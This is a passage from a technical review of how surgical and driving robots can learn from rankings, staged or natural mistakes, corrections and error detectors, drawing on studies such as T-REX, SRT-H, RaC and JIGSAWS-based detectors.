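2. A second network took those numbers, along with the position of the tool's tip, and produced a reward. Training minimized the T-REX ranking loss.
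3. Reinforcement learning adjusted a policy to collect as much of this reward as possible, using 450 simulated robots in parallel.

The policies succeeded about 80% of the time in both tasks. Policies trained on the true reward reached 85% with the spheres and almost 90% with the tissue. Karimi and colleagues report improvements of 64.13% and 44.70% over behavioral cloning, even though the cloned policies learned from an equal number of expert demonstrations. If these are relative gains, cloning succeeded about 49% and 55% of the time.

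Rankings account for only part of the gains. Reinforcement learning also trained the policies through practice in the simulator, which reduces compounding errors whatever the source of the reward.

The experiment did not test trainee data. A program produced the poor demonstrations by sending the tool to a random mixture of attachment points and other places. The simulated rankings came from a hidden true reward, which at each moment was

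1 / (d² + ε)

where d is the distance from the tool to the nearest attachment point and ε is a small constant. These rankings contained no human mistakes. The formula also has no term for damage to other tissue, so the rankings could not have taught the robot to avoid it.

Karimi and colleagues compared only attempts that began from the same scene. Thirty attempts at each of 30 sphere scenes gave 30 × 435 = 13,050 possible pairs. The robot needed 6,525 pairs to reach 80% success with the spheres, but only 815 with the tissue. Residents often repeat the same exercise on a bench, but no two patients present the same starting scene.

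Finally, the team moved the system to a real robot arm and bovine muscle, where it succeeded in five of seven trials. The learned policy proposed 200 paths per trial, and the arm followed the one with the highest predicted reward. The arm then cut with a hand-programmed side-to-side motion. In the two failures, the tool stopped just short of the attachment point. The encoder had reconstructed those scenes badly, probably because real tissue looked different from simulated tissue. Seven trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%.

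Reinforcement learning usually requires a safe place to practice. *TROFI* (2025) describes how a policy can instead train on recordings, without acting. People rank some of the recordings, T-REX learns a reward from them, and that reward is used to label every step in the full dataset for the policy to train on. This would suit surgery, but the policy would miss the practice that probably helped Karimi and colleagues' robot.

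### Grades that could serve as rankings

Numerical scores can be turned into rankings, so LASANA's 314 rated suturing videos alone would yield 49,141 ranked pairs, less any ties. Karimi and colleagues also suggest that the graders don't have to be surgeons. They cite a systematic review which found that untrained people can generally assess surgical skill quickly and accurately from recordings, and a study of simple robotic exercises in which their ratings correlated highly with those of experts.

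*Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) describes a program that uses separate scores for each requirement of a task, such as staying in lane or keeping a safe distance, to infer which requirements matter most. The program then builds a reward that gives those requirements more weight. It learned from 30 demonstrations by a partly trained simulated robot, half of them failures. Policies trained with its reward reached their destination 79% or 90% of the time, depending on the training algorithm, compared with 81% and 93% for a reward designed by experts.

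They also applied the program to the surgeons' ratings in JIGSAWS, but did not train a surgical policy. The method has a serious drawback for trainees because it assumes that people's performance reflects their priorities, so it gives more weight to the requirements they meet well. If every learner driver kept to the speed limit but followed too closely, the program would give less weight to safe distance than to speed.

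Driving instructors could supply more direct judgments. In an undated blog post, Yaak describes an app in which instructors mark mistakes and near misses during lessons. The company plans to train software to flag and explain the same mistakes, and to treat an instructor's rejection of the software's feedback as a reward signal. The instructors' marks would be valuable for reward learning, but Yaak's public L2D data doesn't appear to include them.

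Waymo, the self-driving car company, has released grades for driving, though not for learner drivers. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road. For 479 of them, the public data includes trained raters' scores for three possible five-second paths, most of which a computer model had proposed. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Under these basic rules, a path with a near miss would score 8, the same as a path with both unnecessary braking and inefficiency, although raters can deduct more for severe combinations of faults.

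A driving system called Poutine used this kind of score as its reward and scored 7.99 in Waymo's public contest. AutoVLA, rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. But the contest measured entries with the same score that Poutine had trained on, and the two systems used different training data. A third system, HMVLM, scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning.

### How often raters would misjudge a pair

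T-REX can tolerate some bad grades. When Brown and colleagues scrambled rankings of a simulated hopping robot's attempts, performance held up well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The online workers who ranked Atari attempts made more errors than that in at least some games. Even after Brown and colleagues took the most common of six answers for each pair, only 63% to 88% of the pairs matched the true scores.

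For surgery, LASANA reports the agreement between raters, which can be used to estimate how often they would put a pair of attempts in the wrong order. The estimates below assume that scores follow a bell curve and that raters make independent errors. An order is wrong if it differs from the consensus of a very large panel.

| What the raters scored | Agreement between two raters | Pairs in the wrong order, one rater | Pairs in the wrong order, average of three |
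|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing, overall | 0.80 | 15% | 9% |
| Cutting a circle, overall | 0.49 | 25% | 17% |
| Suturing, handling of tissue only | 0.39 | 29% | 20% |

Averaging three raters would therefore bring overall suturing scores well within the range that T-REX tolerated. Tissue handling, the aspect most closely related to patient safety, would still be outside that range. Raters agreed on it less than on any other aspect of suturing. They agreed on it much more (0.65) in the balloon task, perhaps because a careless cut there makes water leak out.

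Raters may also share a bias, which averaging their ratings can't remove. Funke and colleagues suggest that circle cutting was hard to rate partly because participants who cut faster tended to cut less precisely. If all three raters favored speed, they would agree closely, but their ranking would still be wrong about precision.

### Finding the dangerous moment

A grade for a whole attempt doesn't identify which moment was dangerous. Suppose a resident's otherwise excellent suture includes one pull that tears the tissue. T-REX would label clips from that attempt, including the one with the tear, as better than clips from a clumsier but harmless attempt. With enough recordings, the network could still learn that tearing is bad if attempts with tears usually rank lower.

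That condition can fail even for serious faults. In LASANA, suturing attempts that left the slit open scored only slightly below the rest. If scores follow a bell curve, an attempt with an open slit would outrank one with a closed slit in about 40% of random pairs, so the ranking would give the network only weak evidence that closing the wound mattered.

One remedy is to grade shorter stretches. Waymo's raters first find the moment when a hazard becomes visible, then score what the car might do over the next five seconds. Okamura and Rodriguez y Baena (2026), in *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, trained software to estimate a surgeon's skill scores as the operation proceeds, and found that combining video with instrument motion worked better than either alone. Such estimates could make a reward more detailed, but they may still miss a brief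 slip.

Supervisors' interventions can also show roughly when a mistake happened. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, treats the six seconds before a human takes over as examples of undesirable driving. A driving instructor's use of the second brake could serve the same purpose if the car recorded it. The six-second window is crude because it may include good driving before the mistake. A nervous instructor might also brake when the learner had done nothing wrong.

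Roboticists have begun to build rewards that respond to events within an attempt. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) argues that earlier learned rewards mainly capture overall progress and may miss subtle errors, so its method uses retries to locate mistakes. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains its reward on stalls, setbacks and recoveries in real attempts, including failed ones. The reward in *SARM2* (2026) fell sharply at catastrophic failures in examples of a robot folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard, while a competing model missed such details. These household examples are encouraging, but surgical errors such as a torn vessel may be much harder to see.

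### Rewards that fit the grades but miss the goal

Even perfect grades can produce a bad reward function. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated robots, using 52,326 pairs of attempts per robot, ranked by a known true reward. The learned reward functions ordered more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly, yet policies trained on them often failed.

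| Task | Unseen pairs in the right order | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the person's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth, so the network learned to reward backward movement. That reward was accurate on the recordings, but a robot trained on it with reinforcement learning moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, where the reward was wrong.

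More varied recordings could have prevented this. If some attempts had overshot the mouth and received low grades, the network would have had evidence that further back was not always better. Clumsy trainees can supply such attempts, which experts rarely make.

Varied attempts don't help if the grades favor the wrong thing. LASANA's suturing scores follow speed so closely that a reward of −1 per second, with no information about the wound, would put roughly 87% of pairs of attempts in the graders' order. Karimi and colleagues' learned rewards did no better than that on unseen pairs. Smoothness poses a similar risk, because graders may reward fluent movement whether or not it is safe. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses different preferences to teach fast, aggressive or timid driving in a racing game, which shows how directly the choice of ranking sets the goal.

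Replacing human graders with a formula can make the grades worse. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts possible paths into preferred and rejected groups by a computed score. But *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) found that a planner that ignored all other road users got 79.6 points on a standard driving score, while recorded human driving got only 74.0. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected human judgments of pairs of paths because such a score often penalized drivers for sensible caution.

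Asking graders for their reasons may help separate safety from style. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare simulated off-road drives and say whether they preferred one for its safe clearance, shorter path or smoothness. Surgical educators often give reasons already. *SurgSkill-Bench* (2026) pairs operation videos with skill scores and the evaluators' written comments, although its purpose is to assess surgeons rather than train robots.

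## The case for training on mistakes together with their corrections

A correction shows what to do once the needle has slipped, whereas a low grade only marks the attempt as poor. Researchers who train on corrections argue that a mistake is useful data as long as someone has marked it as a mistake or recorded its repair. They mainly want to address distribution shift, in which a policy reaches situations its training data didn't cover, and recovery demonstrations show it how to act in those that follow a slip.

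### How copying a recovery can teach the mistake

Suppose an engineer has 100 recordings of the same stitch. In 70, the operator places the needle correctly on the first try. In the other 30, the operator places it too shallow, withdraws it and then places it correctly. A cloned policy that samples from the recorded actions will start 30% of its stitches too shallow, though it will also have learned how to correct the mistake.

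The usual remedy is masking, which leaves the mistaken actions out of the sum that training maximizes:

Σ m log π(a | s; θ)

Here m is 0 for the actions that led to the mistake and 1 for all the others. With the 30 shallow placements masked, every remaining example of how to start a stitch is a good one, and the policy still has 30 examples of withdrawing a badly placed needle. Deleting the 30 recordings would also remove the bad placements, but it would remove the withdrawals too. Video of the masked actions can still serve as input, and a policy that takes in the last few seconds of video may need footage of the slip to recognize that a repair is due.

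Instead of masking some actions, the engineer can keep them all and label them. The policy then gets an extra input c that indicates which kind of behavior it is copying, so it becomes π(a | s, c). Labeling also resolves a conflict that masking doesn't, which is that the same image can require opposite movements. For example, an instrument just above a duct is moving down in an ordinary recording but may be moving up in a recovery, and without a label the policy has no input that distinguishes the two cases.

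Both remedies depend on knowing where the mistake begins. A shallow placement may result from a poor grip on the needle several seconds earlier. If the mask starts only when the needle goes in, the policy will still copy the grip.

### Staged errors, machine errors and trainee errors

Researchers get their mistakes from different places, and the source affects what a policy can learn from the correction.

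| Source of the mistake | How it arises | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged error | A person puts the machine in a bad position on purpose, or a program alters a recording | Safe to produce, with a known starting point | May not resemble the mistakes the machine goes on to make |
| The machine's own error | A partly trained policy slips while acting | Matches the policy's current weaknesses | Requires somewhere safe to fail, and goes out of date as the policy improves |
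| Natural trainee error | A resident or learner driver slips while trying to do well | Arises anyway during training | Often unmarked, and the repair may be clumsy or the work of a supervisor |

The experiments below used either staged errors or errors the machine made itself. They support training on corrections in general, but their results apply to residents and learner drivers only if trainees make the same kinds of errors as machines.

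### SRT-H: recovery practice on pig gallbladders

The best-known surgical example is a robot that clips and cuts the duct and the artery connected to the gallbladder so that a surgeon can remove the organ. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided this part of the operation into 17 steps. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on one of the two tubes, cuts it, and then does the same to the other, returning to a starting position after each clip or cut.

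Two neural networks share the work. A news article, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, gives the timing:

1. Every three seconds, a high-level planner examines the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera inside the surgical field.
2. The planner produces a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me," and a correction flag that is either true or false.
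3. If the flag is false, a low-level policy receives the task instruction. If it is true, the policy receives the corrective instruction instead.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

The flag works as the label c. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team stored ordinary and recovery demonstrations in separate folders and set the flag to false for ordinary demonstrations and true for recovery ones. To make a recovery demonstration, the operator deliberately put the robot in a failure state, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, then showed how to recover and finish the step.

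*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which published the recordings, explains that each recovery begins with the instruments already out of place. The operators in effect masked the mistake by starting the recording after it, so there is no movement into the bad position to copy.

The released dataset contains 18,343 demonstrations from 34 pig tissues, of which 13,188 are ordinary and 5,155 (28%) are recoveries. This total matches the figure of about 18,000 on the project page. The figure of 16,000 in news reports may be an earlier count or a subset.

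Hansen and colleagues state that SRT-H's demonstrators were two non-clinical research assistants trained by a surgical resident, although *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes them as surgeons. One of the assistants made 94% of the recordings. Both were practiced at one part of one operation, but neither was a resident, so the recordings contain no natural errors by residents.

The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders that it had not trained on. Nobody took over the controls, although people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. With only eight trials, the true success rate could still be well below 100%. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, so it regularly used its ability to recover.

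The planner predicted the correction flag, which marks when a correction is needed, with 95% accuracy, but it picked the right corrective instruction from 18 possible movements only 70% of the time. If that rate held during the operations and the errors were independent, the planner would get six corrective instructions in a row right about 12% of the time. All eight operations still succeeded, so a wrong instruction probably does little harm in this setting, since the planner can issue a new one three seconds later.

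Kim and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of the system. The first had no corrective instructions, the second had no instrument cameras, the third had a planner that had not learned from corrections given while the robot was running, and the fourth used a single network instead of the two-level design. They compared the versions on success, speed and recovery from bad positions, and concluded that the two-level design helps the robot recover. The comparison doesn't show how much the recovery demonstrations helped, because the project page lists no version trained without them.

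The staged mistakes were also mild. Until the final repetition of each step, the operators used clips that didn't lock and didn't fully close their scissors, so that they could reuse the tissue. The recoveries therefore start from misplaced instruments, which the operator can simply move, rather than from a torn duct or a clip locked onto the wrong tube. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the tissues because of unusual anatomy, such as a branching artery, though surgeons might most need to recover from surprises in those cases. A robot trained on this data can learn to reposition a gripper, but the data contains no examples of stopping a bleed.

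### Staging bad driving

Driving researchers were adding artificial errors to training data years earlier. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples. The Waymo researchers therefore altered some recordings by shifting and turning the car away from the driver's path, then fitting a smooth path back to it. This let them train the policy to return from positions that no driver had been recorded in.

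Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, so copying them all would have been dangerous. Bansal and colleagues added penalties to the loss:

total loss = imitation loss + penalties for undesirable events

The penalties supply information that imitation lacks. If the policy's path is 20 centimeters to one side of the driver's, the imitation loss is the same whether that puts the car on empty road or into the door of a parked car. A collision penalty applies only in the second case. Bansal and colleagues tested in simulation how much each change contributed, then used the resulting model to drive a real car.

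Altering recordings is easy, but the alterations reflect the engineer's idea of what goes wrong. Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning from Mistakes* that such alterations don't easily reproduce the positions a policy drifts into on its own. They also warn that training on altered paths can make the car's normal driving erratic, which is another case of the policy copying the mistake.

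In *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, Beck, Papakipos and Littman (2019) used a human driver who deliberately made poor decisions. Each action had a score showing whether the policy should copy or avoid it, and how strongly. The researchers therefore did not have to delete the bad actions or work out afterward what the driver should have done. In lane-following tests with limited data, their best version outperformed behavioral cloning.

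Negative scores need careful handling, because they indicate what to avoid without indicating what to do instead. Suppose the right steering angle is 0° and the recordings also contain a bad turn of 10° to the right, with a score of −0.5. If training simply multiplied each squared error by its score, it would look for the angle u that minimizes

u² − 0.5(u − 10)²

The answer is −10, so the car would steer 10° to the left even though the data includes an example of the right action. With a score of −1, the formula has no minimum, and training would push the angle further and further left. A method that learns from negative scores must limit their influence. A recovery demonstration avoids the problem by showing the right action directly.

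### RaC: going back before going forward

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, argue that staged errors may not match the ones a policy makes. They let the policy make its own mistakes, on household tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger, and collected the repairs in rounds:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act while a person watches, ready to take over with hand controllers when failure looks imminent.
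3. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar position, which Hu and colleagues call recovery, and then completes the current subtask, which they call correction.
4. End the run there, even if later subtasks remain.
5. Retrain on all the data so far and repeat.

When a person had to step in, the training data included only the person's actions. It included the robot's actions only if the robot had finished the whole task without help. This is the strictest form of masking because it discards whatever the robot did well before the intervention along with the mistake.

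Ending the run after a person intervenes prevents another mismatch. If the policy continued, it would start later subtasks from positions it might never reach without help. In a simulated assembly task, the policy improved faster when runs stopped after the intervention than when they continued.

Moving backward looks like a waste of effort, but Hu and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn than moving forward. A hanger has to go into a collar in one precise way, while many positions above the shirt will do for another attempt. Retries then multiply the chances of success. Suppose one attempt works 60% of the time and the robot can make up to three. If it always gets back to a good starting position, it succeeds

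1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

of the time. If it gets back only 80% of the time, the figure falls to about 85%, which is still far better than 60%.

Ordinary recordings seldom include recoveries or corrections. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.68% of recordings and a correction in 16.58%. People who take over without special instructions also tend to continue with the task instead of recovering. In the simulated task, their takeovers contained 3 to 10 times as much correction as recovery, while Hu and colleagues' procedure kept the ratio between one and two.

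With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and networks, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. Hu and colleagues' comparisons within their own laboratory are more reliable. Their procedure needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to hang shirts equally well. It also consistently beat HG-DAgger, a method in which people take over without being told to go back first.

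Hu and colleagues also report that, across rounds of training, the robot's success rate rose roughly linearly with the average number of recoveries it made in successful runs. Later rounds had more data of every kind, so the pattern doesn't prove that the extra recoveries caused the higher success rate.

A robot can lift a hanger away from a shirt and try again with little harm. In surgery, another attempt with the needle may leave another hole, and once a car has hit a pedestrian, trying again can't undo the injury. For such tasks, the recovery has to begin before the harm, while the needle is still outside the tissue or the car still has room to brake.

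### Grading the correction itself

People and machines often make unnecessary movements while repairing mistakes. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, Zhang (2026) therefore grades every action in a repair. The main experiment used a simulated robot arm, and the teacher was an AI agent that could inspect images, calculate positions and move the robot.

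The agent took over at a point in a failed run where a useful correction was still possible. When the agent judged that it had solved the immediate problem, the original policy was tested by continuing from there. If the policy failed again, the simulator returned to the state where the agent had stopped, and the agent continued its demonstration. The policy's own actions in these tests were never used as examples to copy.

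A separate evaluator then gave each of the agent's actions one of five grades, from 0 for harmful to 1 for effective. Training used only unbroken stretches of at least five actions graded 0.75 or higher. Suppose the agent misses an object, drifts too far left, then comes back and grasps it. The drift is masked, but the return can stay, because moving right was correct once the gripper was too far left.

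The policy in this experiment predicts up to 50 actions at a time, so a block of actions that starts in a good stretch can continue into a bad one. Zhang blanked out the part of the block beyond the good stretch, both as a target and as an input. Otherwise, the excluded actions could have influenced the predictions for the good ones.

The agent's 27 accepted repairs contained 3,974 actions, of which 2,095 (53%) passed the grading. The rest were unsuitable for copying or fell in stretches that were too short.

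| Policy after 2,000 more training updates | Original data only | Original data plus repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Large policy, ten tasks | 78 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Small policy, moving a can | 102 of 130 | 112 of 130 |

The second row comes from an earlier experiment that used 26 repairs but not the action grades. Both policies in each row had the same amount of extra training, so longer training alone does not explain the gains. The gains are still uncertain, partly because Zhang trained each version only once. In the first row, the repairs turned 18 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures. If the repairs made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 7.6% of the time. In the second row, 16 failures became successes and 6 successes became failures, and the corresponding figure is about 5.2%.

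### Corrections for a driving model's failures

A car's mistakes are harder to collect by letting it fail, so most of this work takes place in simulators. Arasteh and colleagues ran a cloned driving planner through recorded traffic and saved the situations from runs that ended in failure. They had no expert to supply the right action. Instead, a program checked each of the planner's candidate paths against the rules, and training minimized

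−log Σ p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability the planner gives to path τ, and the sum runs over the valid paths only. If the planner puts 0.7 on a path that clips a parked van and shares the other 0.3 between two safe paths, the loss is 1.2. Moving the probability to either safe path reduces it.

The cloned planner collided in 38% of runs on recordings of four intersections. Applying the validity loss to the original recordings alone only reduced this to 36%. Applying it to the planner's own mistakes reduced it to 25%, which suggests that the choice of training situations mattered more than the loss itself. But many cars now avoided collisions by staying where they were. When Arasteh and colleagues also counted getting stuck as invalid, collisions fell to 10% and 87% of cars reached their goal, compared with 58.5% with cloning. The other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths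 without reacting to the planner's car.

Some of the 2026 work adds a teacher because ranking bad attempts has limits. Dou (2026), in *FIRE-VLA*, points out that when all of a model's attempts at a situation are poor, ranking them gives little guidance on how to do well. Dou's teacher, a model of the same size, corrects the driving model's own answers using information about what happens next, which the driving model doesn't receive. After two rounds, the driving model had fewer persistent failures and planned about as well as before in ordinary use.

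Human takeovers are another source of corrections. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy trained only on what the expert did after taking over will have small safety margins, because by then the car is already close to danger. They add guidance in words for the moments before the takeover, then let the policy practice in reconstructions of the same scenes. Driving instructors also talk to their pupils before reaching for the brake, so lesson recordings that include sound could supply similar guidance.

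In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) generate new scenes in which a model is likely to fail. They rebuild real streets in a simulator and add a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. A rule-based expert drives each scene correctly, and the model trains on that drive. After each round, they measure how often the model still fails at four levels of difficulty and divide the next batch of scenes among the levels in proportion to the failure rates. If those rates were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the hardest level would get 40% of the new scenes and the easiest 10%.

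Every scene has a matching version with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. These controls are essential because a policy trained only on emergencies can learn to brake for every parked vehicle. For one model, ReCogDrive, leaving them out raised the share of collision-free plans from 75% to 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. Its progress in the scenes without a pedestrian fell from 67% to 22% of normal.

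Luo and colleagues first trained the models to predict good paths along the expert's drives, then trained them in two more rounds for closed-loop driving. They ran closed-loop tests of each stage in 163 simulated scenes.

| Model | Stage | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Before training | 36% | 60% |
| AutoVLA | After training on the expert's drives | 75% | 23% |
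| AutoVLA | After closed-loop training | 12% | 79% |
| ReCogDrive | Before training | 44% | 15% |
| ReCogDrive | After training on the expert's drives | 10% | 43% |
| ReCogDrive | After closed-loop training | 5% | 86% |

AutoVLA's plans had improved when measured on the expert's drives, but the car hit the pedestrian twice as often when it followed its own plans. Corrections that start from the expert's position can therefore make a policy more dangerous in the positions it reaches by itself.

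The models became much more likely to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, but even after five rounds of training on the expert's drives, ReCogDrive braked adequately for the pedestrian in only 18.5% of cases and AutoVLA in 11.5%. The expert always slowed down in advance, so its drives included no examples of recovering from the mistake by braking from the speed at which a careless driver would arrive, which may explain the models' weak braking.

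On a test track with a dummy pedestrian, a real car running ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five trials before training and four of five after training on the expert's drives. The version with closed-loop training, which had done best in simulation, passed safely in only two. Five trials are too few to rank the versions with confidence, but the reversal is a reason to be careful with simulated results.

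### What it would take to use trainees' mistakes

Residents and learner drivers make mistakes naturally, and recordings of them could include errors of judgment that a research assistant would not think to stage. To train a system on these mistakes and their corrections, an engineer would need to know when each mistake began, when its correction began, and who made the correction.

The error labels for JIGSAWS come closest, but they apply to whole gestures. Masking every gesture with a marked error would remove nearly half of the suturing gestures. Many of those contain repeated attempts, so the mask would hide the successful attempt along with the failed one. An engineer would have to split each gesture where the surgeon started correcting the error. Labels this detailed would also help train error detectors.

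The repairs would need checking as well. A resident who drops the needle may pick it up at a poor angle, and a learner who drifts toward the curb may swerve back too far. Zhang's grader rejected nearly half of the actions in an AI agent's successful repairs, so a grader would probably reject many of a beginner's too. A supervisor's repairs may be better, but they start when the supervisor loses patience or becomes alarmed. In a driving lesson, that can leave the policy with many examples of hard braking and few of the earlier, gentler braking that would have made it unnecessary.

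## Using trainee errors to build error detectors and simulators

A machine can learn from a recorded mistake without copying it. An error detector monitors a task and raises an alarm when something goes wrong, and a simulator predicts the result of a given action. Neither performs the task, so neither learns to repeat the mistakes in its training data, unlike a model trained by behavioral cloning.

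### How a surgical error detector works

Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, trained a detector on JIGSAWS, using the error labels that Hutchinson and colleagues had added. It works in four steps:

1. The detector takes in two seconds of video and instrument motion, sampled five times a second. The motion data gives the position, velocity and jaw angle of both instruments.
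2. One network turns each video frame into a list of numbers, and another combines that list with the motion data.
3. The detector compares the result with a fixed set of sentences, each of which names a gesture and an error that can spoil it. These provide context, because the same movement can be right in one gesture and wrong in another. Moving the needle sideways is harmless in the air but may tear tissue when the needle is halfway through.
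4. The output is the probability that the two-second window contains an error.

In training, a ten-frame window counts as an error if any of its frames has an error label. The detector therefore learns to recognize errors that have already begun, rather than warning signs such as a bad grip before the needle slips.

### How accurate the detectors are

Researchers usually report an F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms:

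F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A perfect detector scores 1. On JIGSAWS, adding more kinds of input raised the score slightly.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Instrument motion only (an older detector) | 0.700 |
| Video only | 0.719 |
| Video and sentences | 0.745 |
| Video, sentences and motion | 0.760 |

The last two scores varied by about 0.045 between test rounds, so the gain from adding motion could be chance. The training and test recordings came from the same eight surgeons, which makes the test easier than monitoring a new trainee.

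Roodabeh and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other scores allow an estimate. The best version classified 71.7% of windows correctly and had an F1 of 0.760, which means it correctly flagged about 45% of all windows, correctly ignored 27% and got 28% wrong. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it would have flagged about a third of the error-free windows.

They also trained and tested a version on video of real prostate operations, where the best F1 was 0.746 and the accuracy 62.3%. By the same arithmetic, this version correctly flagged 55% of all windows and correctly ignored only 7%. At least 55% of the test windows must then have contained errors, yet the paper reports errors in about 40% of windows across the whole dataset. Either the eight test videos had unusually many errors, or the researchers averaged the scores in a way this arithmetic doesn't account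 for. If the test videos did have that many errors, a detector that flagged every window would have had an F1 of at least 0.71.

For *SHANDS*, a study of errors in open surgery, Ma, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues (2026) filmed 32 medical trainees and 20 surgeons as they cut and sutured chicken tissue. They worked with surgical educators to define eight types of error, and tested their software on trainees who were not in its training data. It identified the type of error correctly 60.4% of the time with one camera and 68.5% with five. It did best on improper grip (77.3%) and much worse on excessive force (61.8%), which a camera can detect only through its visible effects.

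General-purpose AI models can look for errors without error-labeled training data. *CARES* (Low, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) prompted such models to examine the timing, position and procedure in each clip, and reached mean F1 scores of 54.3 and 52.0 out of 100 on two sets of prostate operations. This kind of judgment is still hard for newer models. In *X-AQA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56.4 when sorting performances into categories such as correct and incorrect, compared with 42.7 for random guessing. That result pools surgery with sport, fitness and rehabilitation, so the score for surgery alone could be quite different.

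Figures for warning time are harder to find than figures for accuracy. Neither Roodabeh and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues measure how long before or after the start of an error their software reacts. Researchers can't use LASANA to measure this because its error labels, from Funke and colleagues, have no timings.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose 1% of moments contain an error. The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of errors, and 95% specificity, meaning that it stays silent in 95% of error-free moments. In 10,000 moments, there are 100 errors and the detector catches 90. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,900 moments, or 495 times. The share of alarms that are right is

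90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Ten minutes of surgery contains 300 two-second windows. At these rates, the surgeon would get about 18 alarms, 15 of them false.

Published tests largely avoid this problem because errors are common in their data. Low and colleagues annotated 20 prostate operations and found errors in 30.3% of frames. But they defined errors broadly, including repeated attempts with the needle and instruments out of view. Mishandled tissue, which includes tissue damage, appeared in only 157 of 111,555 frames, or 0.14%. The table shows how the same hypothetical detector would perform at all three rates.

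| What counts as an error | Share of moments | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Any error that Low and colleagues marked | 30.3% | 89% |
| The example above | 1% | 15% |
| Mishandled tissue only | 0.14% | 2.5% |

*Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery* classed 82.4% of observed errors as "pre-errors," the less serious of its two categories. An alarm meant only for serious errors would therefore have to detect much rarer events than those used to compute the published F1 scores.

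Raising a detector's sensitivity barely increases the share of its alarms that are correct. In the 1% example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would bring that share to only 17%. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

A designer could also require two alarms in a row. If successive results were independent, this would cut false alarms to 0.25% of error-free moments and catch 81% of errors, so 77% of the alarms would be right. But neighboring windows look alike, so whatever caused one false alarm may well cause the next. Waiting for a second alarm also gives the surgeon less time to react.

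How much false alarms matter depends on how the detector is used. A teacher could use it to find possible mistakes in a resident's recordings and dismiss the false alarms in a few minutes. An engineer training a policy on corrections could use it to suggest which actions to mask, and a false alarm would remove only a little good data. But if the detector controlled when a robot stopped, 15 false alarms in ten minutes would make the robot unusable.

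### A failure detector trained only on success

A different kind of detector learns what normal performance looks like and treats departures from it as possible failures. One approach trains several policies on the same task and measures how much their proposed actions differ. The policies tend to agree in familiar situations, so disagreement can indicate a problem. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) used this disagreement to decide when a surgical robot should ask a person for help.

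But policies can agree on an action that then goes wrong, for instance because the tissue slips. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the camera image changes as it should. Their detector uses flow matching, a method that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps.

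Let x₁ be a compressed version of the camera image four steps ahead, and x₀ a sample of random noise. Training mixes the two:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

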